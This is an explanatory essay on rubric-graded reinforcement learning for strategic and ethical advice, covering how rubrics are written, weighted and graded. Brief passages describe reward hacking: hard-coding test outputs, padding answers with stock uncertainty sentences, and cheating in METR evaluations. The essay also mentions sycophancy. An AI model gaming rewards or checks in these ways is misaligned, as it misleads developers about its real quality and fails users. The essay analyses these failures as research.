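# Rubric-graded reinforcement learning for strategic and ethical advice

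## What rubric-graded training is and why judgment is hard to reward

Rubric-graded reinforcement learning trains large language models on tasks that have no answer key. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for a good answer, another model scores each answer against the list, and the score serves as the reward in training. Researchers have written such lists for medical consultations, legal and financial questions, and long research reports. It is harder to tell whether the method can improve strategic and ethical advice, because people disagree about what good advice is and rarely learn whether a particular piece of advice was right.

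### From pretraining to reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. This gives it fluency and broad knowledge, but does not teach it to prefer careful arguments to careless ones, since the text contains plenty of both. Developers therefore train the model further, and much of that later training is reinforcement learning.

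Researchers call the model in training the policy. The policy receives a prompt and generates several answers, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Some mechanism gives each answer a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly, so that high-reward answers become more probable and low-reward answers less so, and the cycle starts again with new prompts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual goal as

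$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, *r* the reward and π<sub>θ</sub> the policy. The second term is a leash. It measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of a fixed reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how much the drift costs. Quality enters the expression only through *r*. If *r* is a poor stand-in for good advice, the same algorithm will make the model better at the poor stand-in.

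The simplest reward, called a verifiable reward, comes from a mechanical check. A program compares the policy's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs its code against software tests, and returns pass or fail. The check takes little compute, and its verdict does not depend on anyone's taste. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) says that verifiable rewards have proved effective in mathematics and coding but leave a gap elsewhere, because no program can determine whether the answer to an open-ended question is correct.

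Human preferences can fill that gap. People pick the better of two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the reward. This works for any prompt where people can compare two answers. Shan and Shao object that the reward model returns only a number, so a developer has to guess why one answer beat another. Preferences also bring people's weaknesses into the training. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point out that a more capable model can have worse judgment if its developer trained it harder to please users. They cite sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user against the merits of the case.

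A rubric puts a written list in place of the overall preference. Each line of the list is a criterion with a weight, and a grader, usually another language model, judges the answer line by line. Shan and Shao give the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here *c<sub>k</sub>* is a criterion, *w<sub>k</sub>* is its weight, and *s* is the grader's score for it, which in the simplest rubrics is 1 for met and 0 for not met. Suppose the owner of a bakery asks whether to accept an offer for her business. A rubric might give 5 points for explaining why it matters that the offer expires before her lease comes up for renewal, 3 for asking about her debts, and 2 for making a recommendation. It might also include a negative criterion that subtracts 4 points for naming a fair price without figures to support it. An answer that explains why the lease timing matters,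 recommends selling, and names a fair price without supporting figures scores 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 out of a possible 10.

In this basic form, the policy still receives a single total, which provides no more explanation than a reward model's score. Developers benefit because they can see which line of the rubric an answer failed and rewrite that line. But they also depend on the grader, which can easily misjudge a line such as "explains why the lease matters".

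### What makes a skill judgment-heavy

The bakery question has no answer key. The result of selling or waiting is known only years later, and only for the option the owner chose, so nobody can compare the two. Two experienced advisers may read the same accounts and disagree. A good answer must also weigh the expiring lease against her wish to stop getting up at three in the morning, not just mention both.

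Ethical advice has the same difficulties, and there are fewer facts to check it against. For example, a woman's father keeps asking her what the doctor said, but her brother wants to keep his dementia diagnosis from him. Seeing how things turned out would not settle whether she owed her father the truth.

Epistemic caution, meaning care about how much one claims to know, is hard to grade even when most of the facts can be checked. For example, a man who has read about a study of forty patients might ask whether he can stop taking his cholesterol drug. An expert could check most of the answer, but it is harder to tell whether the answer expresses the right degree of confidence. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right, can be measured only over many answers, so a grader looking at one answer has to judge whether its tone fits the evidence.

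Cooper and colleagues call questions at the far end of this range conceptual. A conceptual question has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for reaching one, yet people can make progress on it by argument. Most philosophical questions are conceptual. Many practical subjects also have a conceptual part. Choosing a fair voting rule, for example, depends on what "fair" should mean as well as on mathematics. Cooper and colleagues therefore rate arguments rather than conclusions. They observe that few large philosophical debates have ever ended, but that both sides often agree on which arguments matter. That seems right, but rating arguments is not enough for an adviser, because the bakery owner needs a recommendation as well as a fair account of the arguments.

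Their dataset holds 951 critiques of short position texts, with expert ratings for qualities such as clarity, correctness and strength. One position text is meant to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. One critique makes this point. In another, the objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports Dahlia's belief, which one can do without endorsing it.

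Three raters gave the failed critique full marks for clarity, for sticking to one issue and for aiming at something central to the position. Their overall scores for it were 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.95, 1 and 1 for the sound critique. A rubric that added up the three marks would have given a worthless objection a high score. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the failed critique's strength at 0.9, while no human rated it above 0.1. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. If Opus 4 had been the grader in a training run, the policy would have learned to write more critiques of that kind.

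### Reliability, validity and reward hacking

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings agree. Four people in the same dataset rated a critique of approval voting, in which voters may back as many candidates as they like. Their overall scores were close (0.35, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.29), but their scores for the critique's strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. So raters can agree on how good an argument is overall while disagreeing about its specific merits, and a rubric that scores each quality separately will show that disagreement.

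Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is said to measure, and a very reliable score can lack it. Software tests are the clearest example of such a score, since the same code will normally pass or fail in the same way every time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected roughly half of the ones that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. METR does not read this as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise after feedback. The agents also dated from mid-2024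 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even with better agents, the tests would still measure only part of what the maintainers wanted.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or even while making it worse. A policy rewarded for passing software tests may write code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Reward hacking can be harder to notice in advice. If a rubric gives points for acknowledging uncertainty, the policy can earn them by ending every answer with the same sentence about how hard it is to be sure, even when the facts are clear.

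Cheating can distort measurements as well as training. METR estimated the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long people need to do them. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The evaluators had a definition of cheating to apply, but it is much less obvious how to define it for ethical advice that meets every rubric criterion and still misses the point.

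### Evidence that models lag where checking is expensive

If reward drives improvement, models should be weaker at tasks where good rewards are hard to provide. METR's Frontier Risk Report for February to March 2026 found roughly this pattern. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report as saying that agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". But the report found that agents were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify and they can easily try many approaches. METR based this second finding on publicly reported anecdotes, which it found consistent with its own results on a coding test called MirrorCode.

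The pace of progress is weaker evidence for the same point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the metrics showing an acceleration in AI capabilities were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. It cautioned that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much, but it did not measure a slower trend in judgment.

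In November 2026, METR followed up with tasks that call for more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same article says newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Both statements can be true only if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. METR's own post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting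 harder to measure.

Newsroom America also reports a comparison from OpenAI in which its models did worse on real tasks that employees had assigned than on METR's original tasks, which were more verifiable. The original tasks were also easier, so the two sets differ in more than verifiability.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index measures the gap, at least for argument, by combining three tests. The largest, with 60% of the weight, compares a model's ratings of arguments with expert ratings, using an expanded version of the dataset that contains Aunt Dahlia. Another checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent with one another. The last consists of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues put the highest realistic score at about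 91 because the experts do not fully agree.

The index's component scores are more informative than its total. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right on the decision-theory questions, which have an answer key, but the best models remain well below the estimated ceiling on rating arguments. This is what one would expect if skill follows checkable feedback. The consistency test does not fit that explanation, because a program can easily check whether a model has given "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone, yet models fall well short there too. An easy check probably helps only when models have been trained on it. Scores on the index have also risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off, so this sort of judgment is improving under present methods, though it appears to lag behind skills with checkable answers.

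### History and present use

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays. In 2022, Constitutional AI, from researchers at Anthropic, brought written principles into training. A model criticized and compared answers using a fixed list of principles, and those judgments supplied the feedback. Two approaches from OpenAI followed in 2024. Rule-based rewards turned short natural-language rules about safe behavior directly into part of the reward, and deliberative alignment taught models to reason over written safety policies. These methods all applied general rules across many prompts. In 2025, researchers began writing a separate rubric for each prompt. Rubrics as Rewards derived its criteria from reference answers, and another group extracted a checklist from each user's instructions.

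Shan and Shao describe general principles and prompt-specific rubrics in the same probabilistic terms. A constitution is a distribution over possible criteria before the prompt is known, written *P*(R), and a prompt-specific rubric is a draw from *P*(R|*x*), the distribution given the prompt *x*. They do not suggest that most systems calculate these distributions, and the notation is useful mainly for showing what each approach assumes. General principles have to transfer to cases their writers never considered, while the quality of a prompt-specific rubric depends on the person or model that wrote it.

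By 2026 the method had spread widely in research. Shan and Shao tabulate nineteen methods and cite fifteen of them to papers dated 2026, including systems for images, audio and agents that carry out long tasks. Some now revise their rubrics while the policy trains. Chen and colleagues also describe a shift from using rubrics for evaluation, up to 2023, to using them as a reward signal in 2025 and 2026. The number of papers is good evidence that researchers are interested, but it only weakly indicates how much of a commercial model's training uses rubrics.

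Human experts have put their largest rubric-writing efforts into fields with settled professional standards. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten for each. Chen and colleagues give the cost of such work as the main reason to have models write rubrics instead, and they warn that a bad rubric can misdirect training as well as fail to help it. A physician drafting criteria can start from clinical guidelines, and a lawyer from statutes, but someone drafting them for the bakery owner has much less to start from.

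## Writing the rubric

Take a case about as hard as the bakery owner's. The director of a small charity asks whether to spend its reserves on opening a second site. The charity has £240,000 in the bank and spends £30,000 a month, of which one grant covers £20,000 and donations cover the rest. The new site would cost £120,000 to open and £10,000 a month to run. The director does not say whether the funder will renew the grant. A rubric for this question might look like this:

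| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Works out how long the reserves would last | +5 |
| Names the missing fact: whether the funder will renew the grant | +4 |
| Compares the expansion with a small, reversible pilot | +4 |
| Says what would change the advice | +3 |
| Invents a figure | −5 |
| Recommends a course without stating confidence | −3 |

The rubric's top line carries the most points because so much depends on the arithmetic. If the grant ends, the charity's reserves last twelve months if it hasn't expanded, but four months if it has, because it would have £120,000 left and lose £30,000 a month. Every other line reflects a choice that another author might have made differently, and most of the evidence about those choices comes from medicine and law.

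### One rubric for every question, or one for each

A general rubric takes little work, because an author writes it once, and it applies the same standard to every answer. It might give points for accuracy, considering alternatives and admitting uncertainty. But an answer can meet all of these criteria without addressing the grant, which is what matters in this case.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, worked less well than rubrics written for each prompt. They think the generic list missed what particular questions required and the mistakes that are common in answers to them. The comparison is partly confounded, because the model that wrote the prompt-specific rubrics had also seen a reference answer to each question, which gave its rubrics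 information that the generic list lacked. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar result for human-written criteria, with query-specific rubrics identifying the better of two answers more accurately than generic ones.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews how people and models grade legal exams, and identifies a rubric written for the task as the most effective way to bring a model's grades into line with human ones. One grader in the review used ten general criteria on German case solutions and still agreed well with human markers, but it also had the reference solution. So a grader needs content specific to the task, which can come from a model answer or a rubric. Nobody has a model answer for the charity director, so the rubric has to supply that content.

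General criteria do have one advantage over prompt-specific ones, whose writer must decide in advance what matters and may be wrong. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants, therefore applies all of its rubrics to every conversation. Even a chat that looks purely administrative gets a safety score, since it may hide a clinical risk. The charity rubric combines positive criteria specific to its question with two negative ones that would suit almost any request for advice.

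### Experts or models as authors

The obvious people to write a rubric are those who do the work it covers, and physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how each criterion states one expectation, such as factual accuracy or when to refer a patient to more urgent care. The median conversation has 11 criteria. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces one with ten, in which an emergency physician reports that cardiac arrests in her unit have risen to around 15 a month.

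Rubrics written by experts can still leave their choices unexplained. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, argues that HealthBench does not explain why some criteria count more than others or tie its criteria to the medical evidence. GAPS derives its own rubrics from clinical guidelines. Relying on experts is also slow. Nagl reports that each item of one Chinese legal benchmark took about three hours of expert time.

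*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead used models to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Several models each draft criteria using a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics, because criteria drafted from the question alone tend to be too general. A further pass merges the drafts, removes duplicates and settles conflicts. Next, in a step called difficulty evolution, a model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional rather than just excellent. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a check that the code handles edge cases in linear time. Medical and writing prompts end up with more than 30 criteria on average, nearly three times HealthBench's median.

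To see what each step contributed, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the rubrics that each stage produced. It scored 60.9 on HealthBench with rubrics that one model had written unaided. Adding the sample answers and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. HealthBench applies physicians' criteria, so these results are decent evidence that the models' criteria overlap with what physicians would list, but they don't show whether physicians would prefer the resulting answers.

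Studies that directly compare human-written and model-written rubrics disagree. Gunjal and colleagues trained their policy on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The policy scored 34.8% when trained with physicians' rubrics and practically the same, 35.9%, with rubrics that a model wrote after seeing a reference answer. The score fell to 32.0% when the model wrote the rubrics without a reference answer.

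Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger gap. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, favoring pairs that are hard to judge, including many in which the worse answer looks better because it is longer, tidier or more confident. Seven models had to choose the better answer in each pair, using either their own rubric or one written by people. With the human rubrics they were right 73% to 85% of the time, and with their own only 47% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues had two of the models generate more rubrics or revise them, but neither method closed the gap. Newer models may do better.

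One of their examples is close to the charity director's problem. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric gives credit for asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it fails an answer that asks for the rate and passes one that assumes 3%. Gunjal and colleagues publish a science rubric with a similar flaw. A question about solubility mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and the rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work but none for querying the word.

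The two sets of results are consistent if models are good at turning a sound answer into criteria but much worse at working out from the question alone what a sound answer needs. Requests for advice usually come without a sound answer to work from, so models have to do the task they are worse at. A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the rubric and a person correct it. In *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, human revision made rubrics stricter, mostly because the models' criteria had been too permissive or had left too much unstated.

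### Yes-or-no criteria and graded ones

Most of these systems judge a criterion as met or not met. According to Nagl's review, graders agree more often on these verdicts than on partial credit, and Li and colleagues add that such verdicts make training more stable. But Nagl also points out that some of this agreement arises only because a coarse scale loses information. For example, an answer to the charity director that mentions a pilot in half a sentence would get the same 4 points as one that suggests running the new service from a borrowed hall for three months, puts the cost at about a tenth of opening the site, and says how many families would have to turn up.

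*PatientAgentBench* uses a scale from 1 to 5 because it can separate models that would all pass a yes-or-no test. When a routine conversation gives the assistant little chance to show a skill, the default score is 4, which keeps the 5 for assistants that found and dealt with a real complication. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses graded criteria in training. Its grader gives each item a whole number, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum. If the scoring call fails, the answer gets 0.4 regardless of its quality, so a grader failure can produce the same number as a mediocre answer. Nagl would record failed checks, criteria that do not apply, and uncertain verdicts separately.

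Splitting a criterion is another way to recover the lost detail. The charity's pilot line could become two: "describes a pilot that the charity could abandon cheaply" and "says what result would justify expanding". Nagl favors a few yes-or-no requirements for each step of an answer and warns that splitting further does not always help. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) automates the process by repeatedly dividing broad criteria, discarding redundant ones, and adjusting the weights of those that still overlap. Without that adjustment, two criteria that nearly always go together would count the same quality twice.

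### Weights and penalties

Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and one version of their reward gives these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The labels made little difference in their tests. A policy trained without them scored 38.8% on HealthBench prompts, and one trained with them scored 37.2%. Cutting the rubrics down to their essential criteria had a larger effect, lowering the score to 34.9%. So for training on thousands of prompts, having the right criteria may matter more than adjusting their weights.

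For any single question, though, the weights can decide which answer wins. Here are four answers to the charity director, with a maximum of 16 points:

| Answer | What it does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Meets every positive criterion except the pilot; breaks no negative one | 12 |
| B | Meets every positive criterion but invents a figure | 11 |
| C | Meets every positive criterion, invents a figure and states no confidence | 8 |
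| D | Blank | 0 |

A beats B by one point. That seems right, since the director can ask about a pilot later but might sign a lease because of the £6,000 a month in new donations that B made up. If the author had made the pilot worth 6 points instead of 4, B would have won. C's score is harder to defend, because C flatly tells the director to expand, relies on made-up income, and still earns half the available points.

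This happens because the rubric is compensatory: strengths in one place make up for errors in another. HealthBench's scoring is compensatory too. Nagl describes a Polish study that shows how large the resulting grading errors can be. A model used the examiners' own criteria and solution to grade three model-written judgments from an exam for a body that hears procurement appeals. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37.

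Some designs limit how far an answer's strengths can offset its faults. *PatientAgentBench* lists failure conditions that force the lowest score whatever else the assistant did well. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) repairs existing rubrics by adding caps on the score or rules that no strength can offset a particular fault. If the charity rubric gave 0 to any answer with an invented figure, B and C would both drop to 0. That would protect the director, but a thorough answer with one invented figure would score the same as a blank page.

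How well penalties work depends heavily on who applies them. When Li and colleagues added negative criteria to their medical rubrics, the policy scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for positive criteria alone. They attribute the drop to graders being less accurate on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics made no difference. They suspect that models write weak ones, because writing a useful one requires anticipating how answers will go wrong. Models wrote the penalties in both studies, so the results do not rule out that penalties written carefully by humans could help.

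Gunjal and colleagues phrase their pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that an answer gains points for avoiding them. Suppose the charity rubric gave 5 points for inventing no figure and 3 for making no recommendation without stating confidence. The gaps between the four answers would stay the same, but the blank page would score 8 out of 24 because it contains no figures or recommendations.

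### How specific a criterion may be

*ExecRubrics* (2026) notes, citing older research on school assessment, that vague criteria lead raters to interpret a rubric inconsistently or fall back on the overall impression it was supposed to replace. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric that asks for a helpful, factual and clear answer. A grader using it may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return an item when the shop's policy allows 30.

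The usual remedy is to put the answer into the criterion. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tell the model that writes their rubrics to avoid criteria like "Mentions the capital city of Canada" and to write that the capital is Ottawa, so the grader doesn't need to know the answer already. They also warn that a rubric made up only of "mentions A" and "mentions B" is poor, and suggest as a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half the criteria.

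This works for capitals but causes problems when a question has more than one defensible answer. One medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues concerns a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives a total dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, and the reference answer recommends a cautious partial dose. The rubric gives 5 points for recommending "about 150" in the first four hours. An answer that argued well for a somewhat different partial dose would earn none of those points, while one that guessed 150 would earn all 5.

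Under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, and Nagl adopts this rule for rubrics. In practice, credit goes to the reasoning and not the bare result, much as Cooper and colleagues rate arguments instead of conclusions. In the charity rubric, a criterion can safely include the figures of twelve months and four months, because they follow from the director's own numbers. "Advises against expanding" should not be a criterion, because two good advisers could disagree about it.

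The pilot line is borderline. An adviser who concludes that the charity cannot risk any new commitment until the funder decides may reasonably leave out the pilot. If answer A did this, the grader could keep the pilot in the total, which gives 12 out of 16 and penalises a sound argument, or remove it, which gives 12 out of 12 and full marks for doing less. Nagl works through a similar problem, in which a student's defensible early decision means that a later step never arises, and finds no automatic solution, so somebody has to decide how many marks the shorter route deserves.

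Open criteria also rely more on the grader's judgment, which a rubric is meant to reduce. A grader can easily check whether an answer contains the number four, but it must use judgment to decide whether an answer gives a good reason for waiting.

### Telling very good answers from good ones

Most rubrics are best at identifying poor answers. *Chasing the Tail* argues that accuracy among good answers matters more for training, because a policy produces fewer poor answers as it improves. If the rubric ranks good answers wrongly, training pushes the policy toward whatever the rubric overrates.

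The argument has a mathematical form. Rank all the answers that the starting model might give by their rubric score, from *u* = 0 for the lowest to *u* = 1 for the highest, and let *q*(*u*) be the true quality of the answer at rank *u*. Under the training goal from the previous section, where β sets the cost of drifting from the starting model, the average true quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

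The factor *e*<sup>*u*/β</sup> grows exponentially with rank. With β at 0.1, the top tenth of answers carries about 63% of the weight, so a mistake there does far more harm than the same mistake near the bottom. *Chasing the Tail* calculated that a reward that ranked only the best tenth correctly came close to the ideal result once training had moved the policy a moderate distance. A reward that was wrong about the best answers seemed to work early on, then led to a collapse. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions, including that quality is spread evenly across the starting model's answers, but the importance of ranking the best answers correctly does not seem to depend on them.

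The practical method resembles RubricHub's last step. A model takes the two answers that score highest under the current rubric, works out how they differ, and adds or sharpens a criterion to separate them. Then it repeats this with the new rubric. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion that only one of them met, about the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

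Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and comparing its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. On health questions, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics from the prompt alone. Refining the rubrics on a pair of good answers barely raised this, to 22.4%, but using a pair of very good answers raised it to 26.5%, and using four pairs from a varied set of strong models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, so some of this gain may reflect its biases. The score on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

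Even the refined rubrics were not very good at comparing strong answers. They matched GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of pairs of stronger answers, up from 40.3%, counting ties as misses. On pairs of weaker answers, they matched it 69.8% of the time.

Applying the method to advice raises a further difficulty. Suppose two answers to the charity director both score 16. One also points out that the new site's lease would outlast the money by years, which looks like a good criterion to add. The other also proposes a communications plan, which isn't worth points. A model asked how the answers differ will find both differences, so it needs some basis for rewarding only the point about the lease. In medicine, clinical guidelines can often provide that basis.

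### Whether good judgment can be written down

"Virtue and Reason" (1979), by the philosopher John McDowell, gives a reason to think that any rubric for ethical advice must fall short. McDowell argues that a kind person sees what a situation calls for, much as one sees that a friend is upset, and does not work from a code. If she wrote down what kindness requires, she would keep finding cases where applying the text mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though her views had not changed. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability of virtue. McDowell supports it with Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, in which even "add 2" does not force anyone to write 1,002 after 1,000. People continue the series in the same way because they share a training and a sense of what counts as the same.

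The charity rubric can easily fail this way. Comparing a second site with a small, reversible pilot is usually good advice. But suppose the second site is a refuge for families fleeing violence. A pilot that closes after three months might leave them worse off than if it had never opened, so a wise adviser might not suggest one. The adviser would then lose 4 points for correctly leaving out the pilot.

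Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes a related complaint about marking students' work. Some essays are better or worse as a whole than their marks on the separate criteria suggest. Markers also find merits and faults that plainly matter but aren't among the criteria. Sadler prefers to judge the whole piece first and then explain the judgment, using whatever criteria are relevant to that piece.

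*JudgmentBench* (2026) offers some modern support. Practicing attorneys assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, which models had written at three intended levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908. When they scored answers with rubrics, it was 0.150. Nagl gives two reasons for caution. The levels changed every aspect of an answer at once, which suits an overall comparison, whereas real answers tend to be strong on some issues and weak on others. Also, nobody had checked beforehand that the rubrics worked on answers of graded quality.

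Defenders of rubrics can reply that McDowell argues against a universal code, and a rubric written for one prompt is not one. A rubric writer who knows that the site is a refuge can delete the line about a pilot without changing the rubric for the next charity. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that also favors this approach. For any fixed, finite list of criteria, some possible standard of quality has no correlation with the list's scores. The theorem does not show that anyone holds such a standard, but it gives a reason to let criteria vary with the task.

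I think this reply succeeds against the charge that rubrics are codes.

It does not explain where the rubric writer's own judgment comes from. Choosing the right criteria for a refuge takes the kind of perception McDowell had in mind, and when models write 110,000 rubrics, the models need that perception. Sadler's complaint also still applies, because the rubric writer fixes the criteria before reading the answers. Suppose an answer includes the fact that a donor gave half the reserves on condition that the charity spend them on existing services. That fact could settle the question, but it earns no credit if the rubric has no criterion for it. Some methods revise rubrics during training and could add the missing criterion later, if a person or model recognizes its importance.

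Another reply is that the grader need not apply the rubric mechanically. It can award the 4 points to an answer that explains why a pilot would harm the families, on the grounds that this compares the options well enough. Human examiners do this all the time. But the score then depends on the grader's judgment, which can be poor, as Claude Opus 4's high rating for the failed Aunt Dahlia critique shows. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that the way an agent interprets its rules expresses its values, and that no further rule can guarantee it will interpret them as intended.

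Discretion also has a drawback, because the more of it a grader has, the closer its score comes to the overall impression that rubrics were meant to replace. As a compromise, Nagl reserves a small share of the points, perhaps a tenth, for sound ideas that the rubric's author did not foresee, and requires a written reason for awarding them. In the charity rubric that would be 1.6 points. An answer that spotted the donor's condition but left out the pilot would score at most 13.6, still below one that suggested a pilot but missed the condition.

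## Choosing and testing the grader

The more discretion a rubric leaves, the more the reward depends on the grader. If an answer to the charity director includes the suggestion that she "might test demand first", the grader has to decide whether that counts as comparing the expansion with a pilot. A training run needs a very large number of these decisions, so developers choose a grader for its price and speed as well as its judgment.

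### Setting up a grader

A developer can send the grader the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. Human raters who like one feature of a piece of work tend to rate its other features higher too, which psychologists call the halo effect. Similarly, a grader that has just credited an answer's arithmetic may give too much credit to its half-sentence on a pilot. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, grade one criterion at a time by default for this reason. The charity rubric would then need six requests instead of one, but in their tests this method cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as grading whole rubrics. Their main conclusions were the same either way.

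Most graders are general-purpose language models with a prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three cheap ones, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict. One of these, Perplexity's Decider, is a fine-tuned open model. The other, Jev, judged about 5,000 answer-criterion pairs in 29 seconds for six cents. The language models took 14 to 105 minutes and cost between $1.80 and $20 for the same work. Jev was significantly less accurate than a language model in only four of 27 comparisons, and the Decider in five. However, decision models don't explain their verdicts, so a developer can't read why an answer failed.

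The grader can also choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. In JudgmentBench, where attorneys ranked legal answers far better by comparing pairs than by using rubrics, GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern more weakly. According to Nagl, its correlation with the attorneys' orderings was 0.38 in pairs and 0.20 with the rubric. But on four US law-school exams, comparing pairs of answers using the professor's rubric worked no better than scoring each answer with it.

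Pairwise choices can also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared model graders with 25,139 expert ratings of research hypotheses. The graders did better when choosing between two hypotheses than when scoring each one, because their scores bunched around the middle of the scale. But their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question in logically equivalent ways.

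### Position, length and a taste for machine prose

In pairwise comparisons, some graders favor an answer because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this bias in 21 graders, as part of a study with about 541,000 judgments. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased grader would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was 19 points away. Grading each pair in both orders exposes the bias but doubles the number of grader calls.

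An answer's length seems to affect graders less than it used to. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict (below 0.011 for every grader), though they used only one prompt. Rubrics can restore the advantage of longer answers, which have more chances to meet each criterion. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had models write missing sections of research papers. Without a length limit, the models wrote up to three times as much as the human authors and tended to score higher for it.

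In Lin's *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same exam question scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. Yet Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and scored no better on average. Lin concludes that the graders were rewarding the points an answer covered rather than its length. Rewarding coverage is harmless in an exam, but an adviser who covers everything may bury the one thing the director needs to know.

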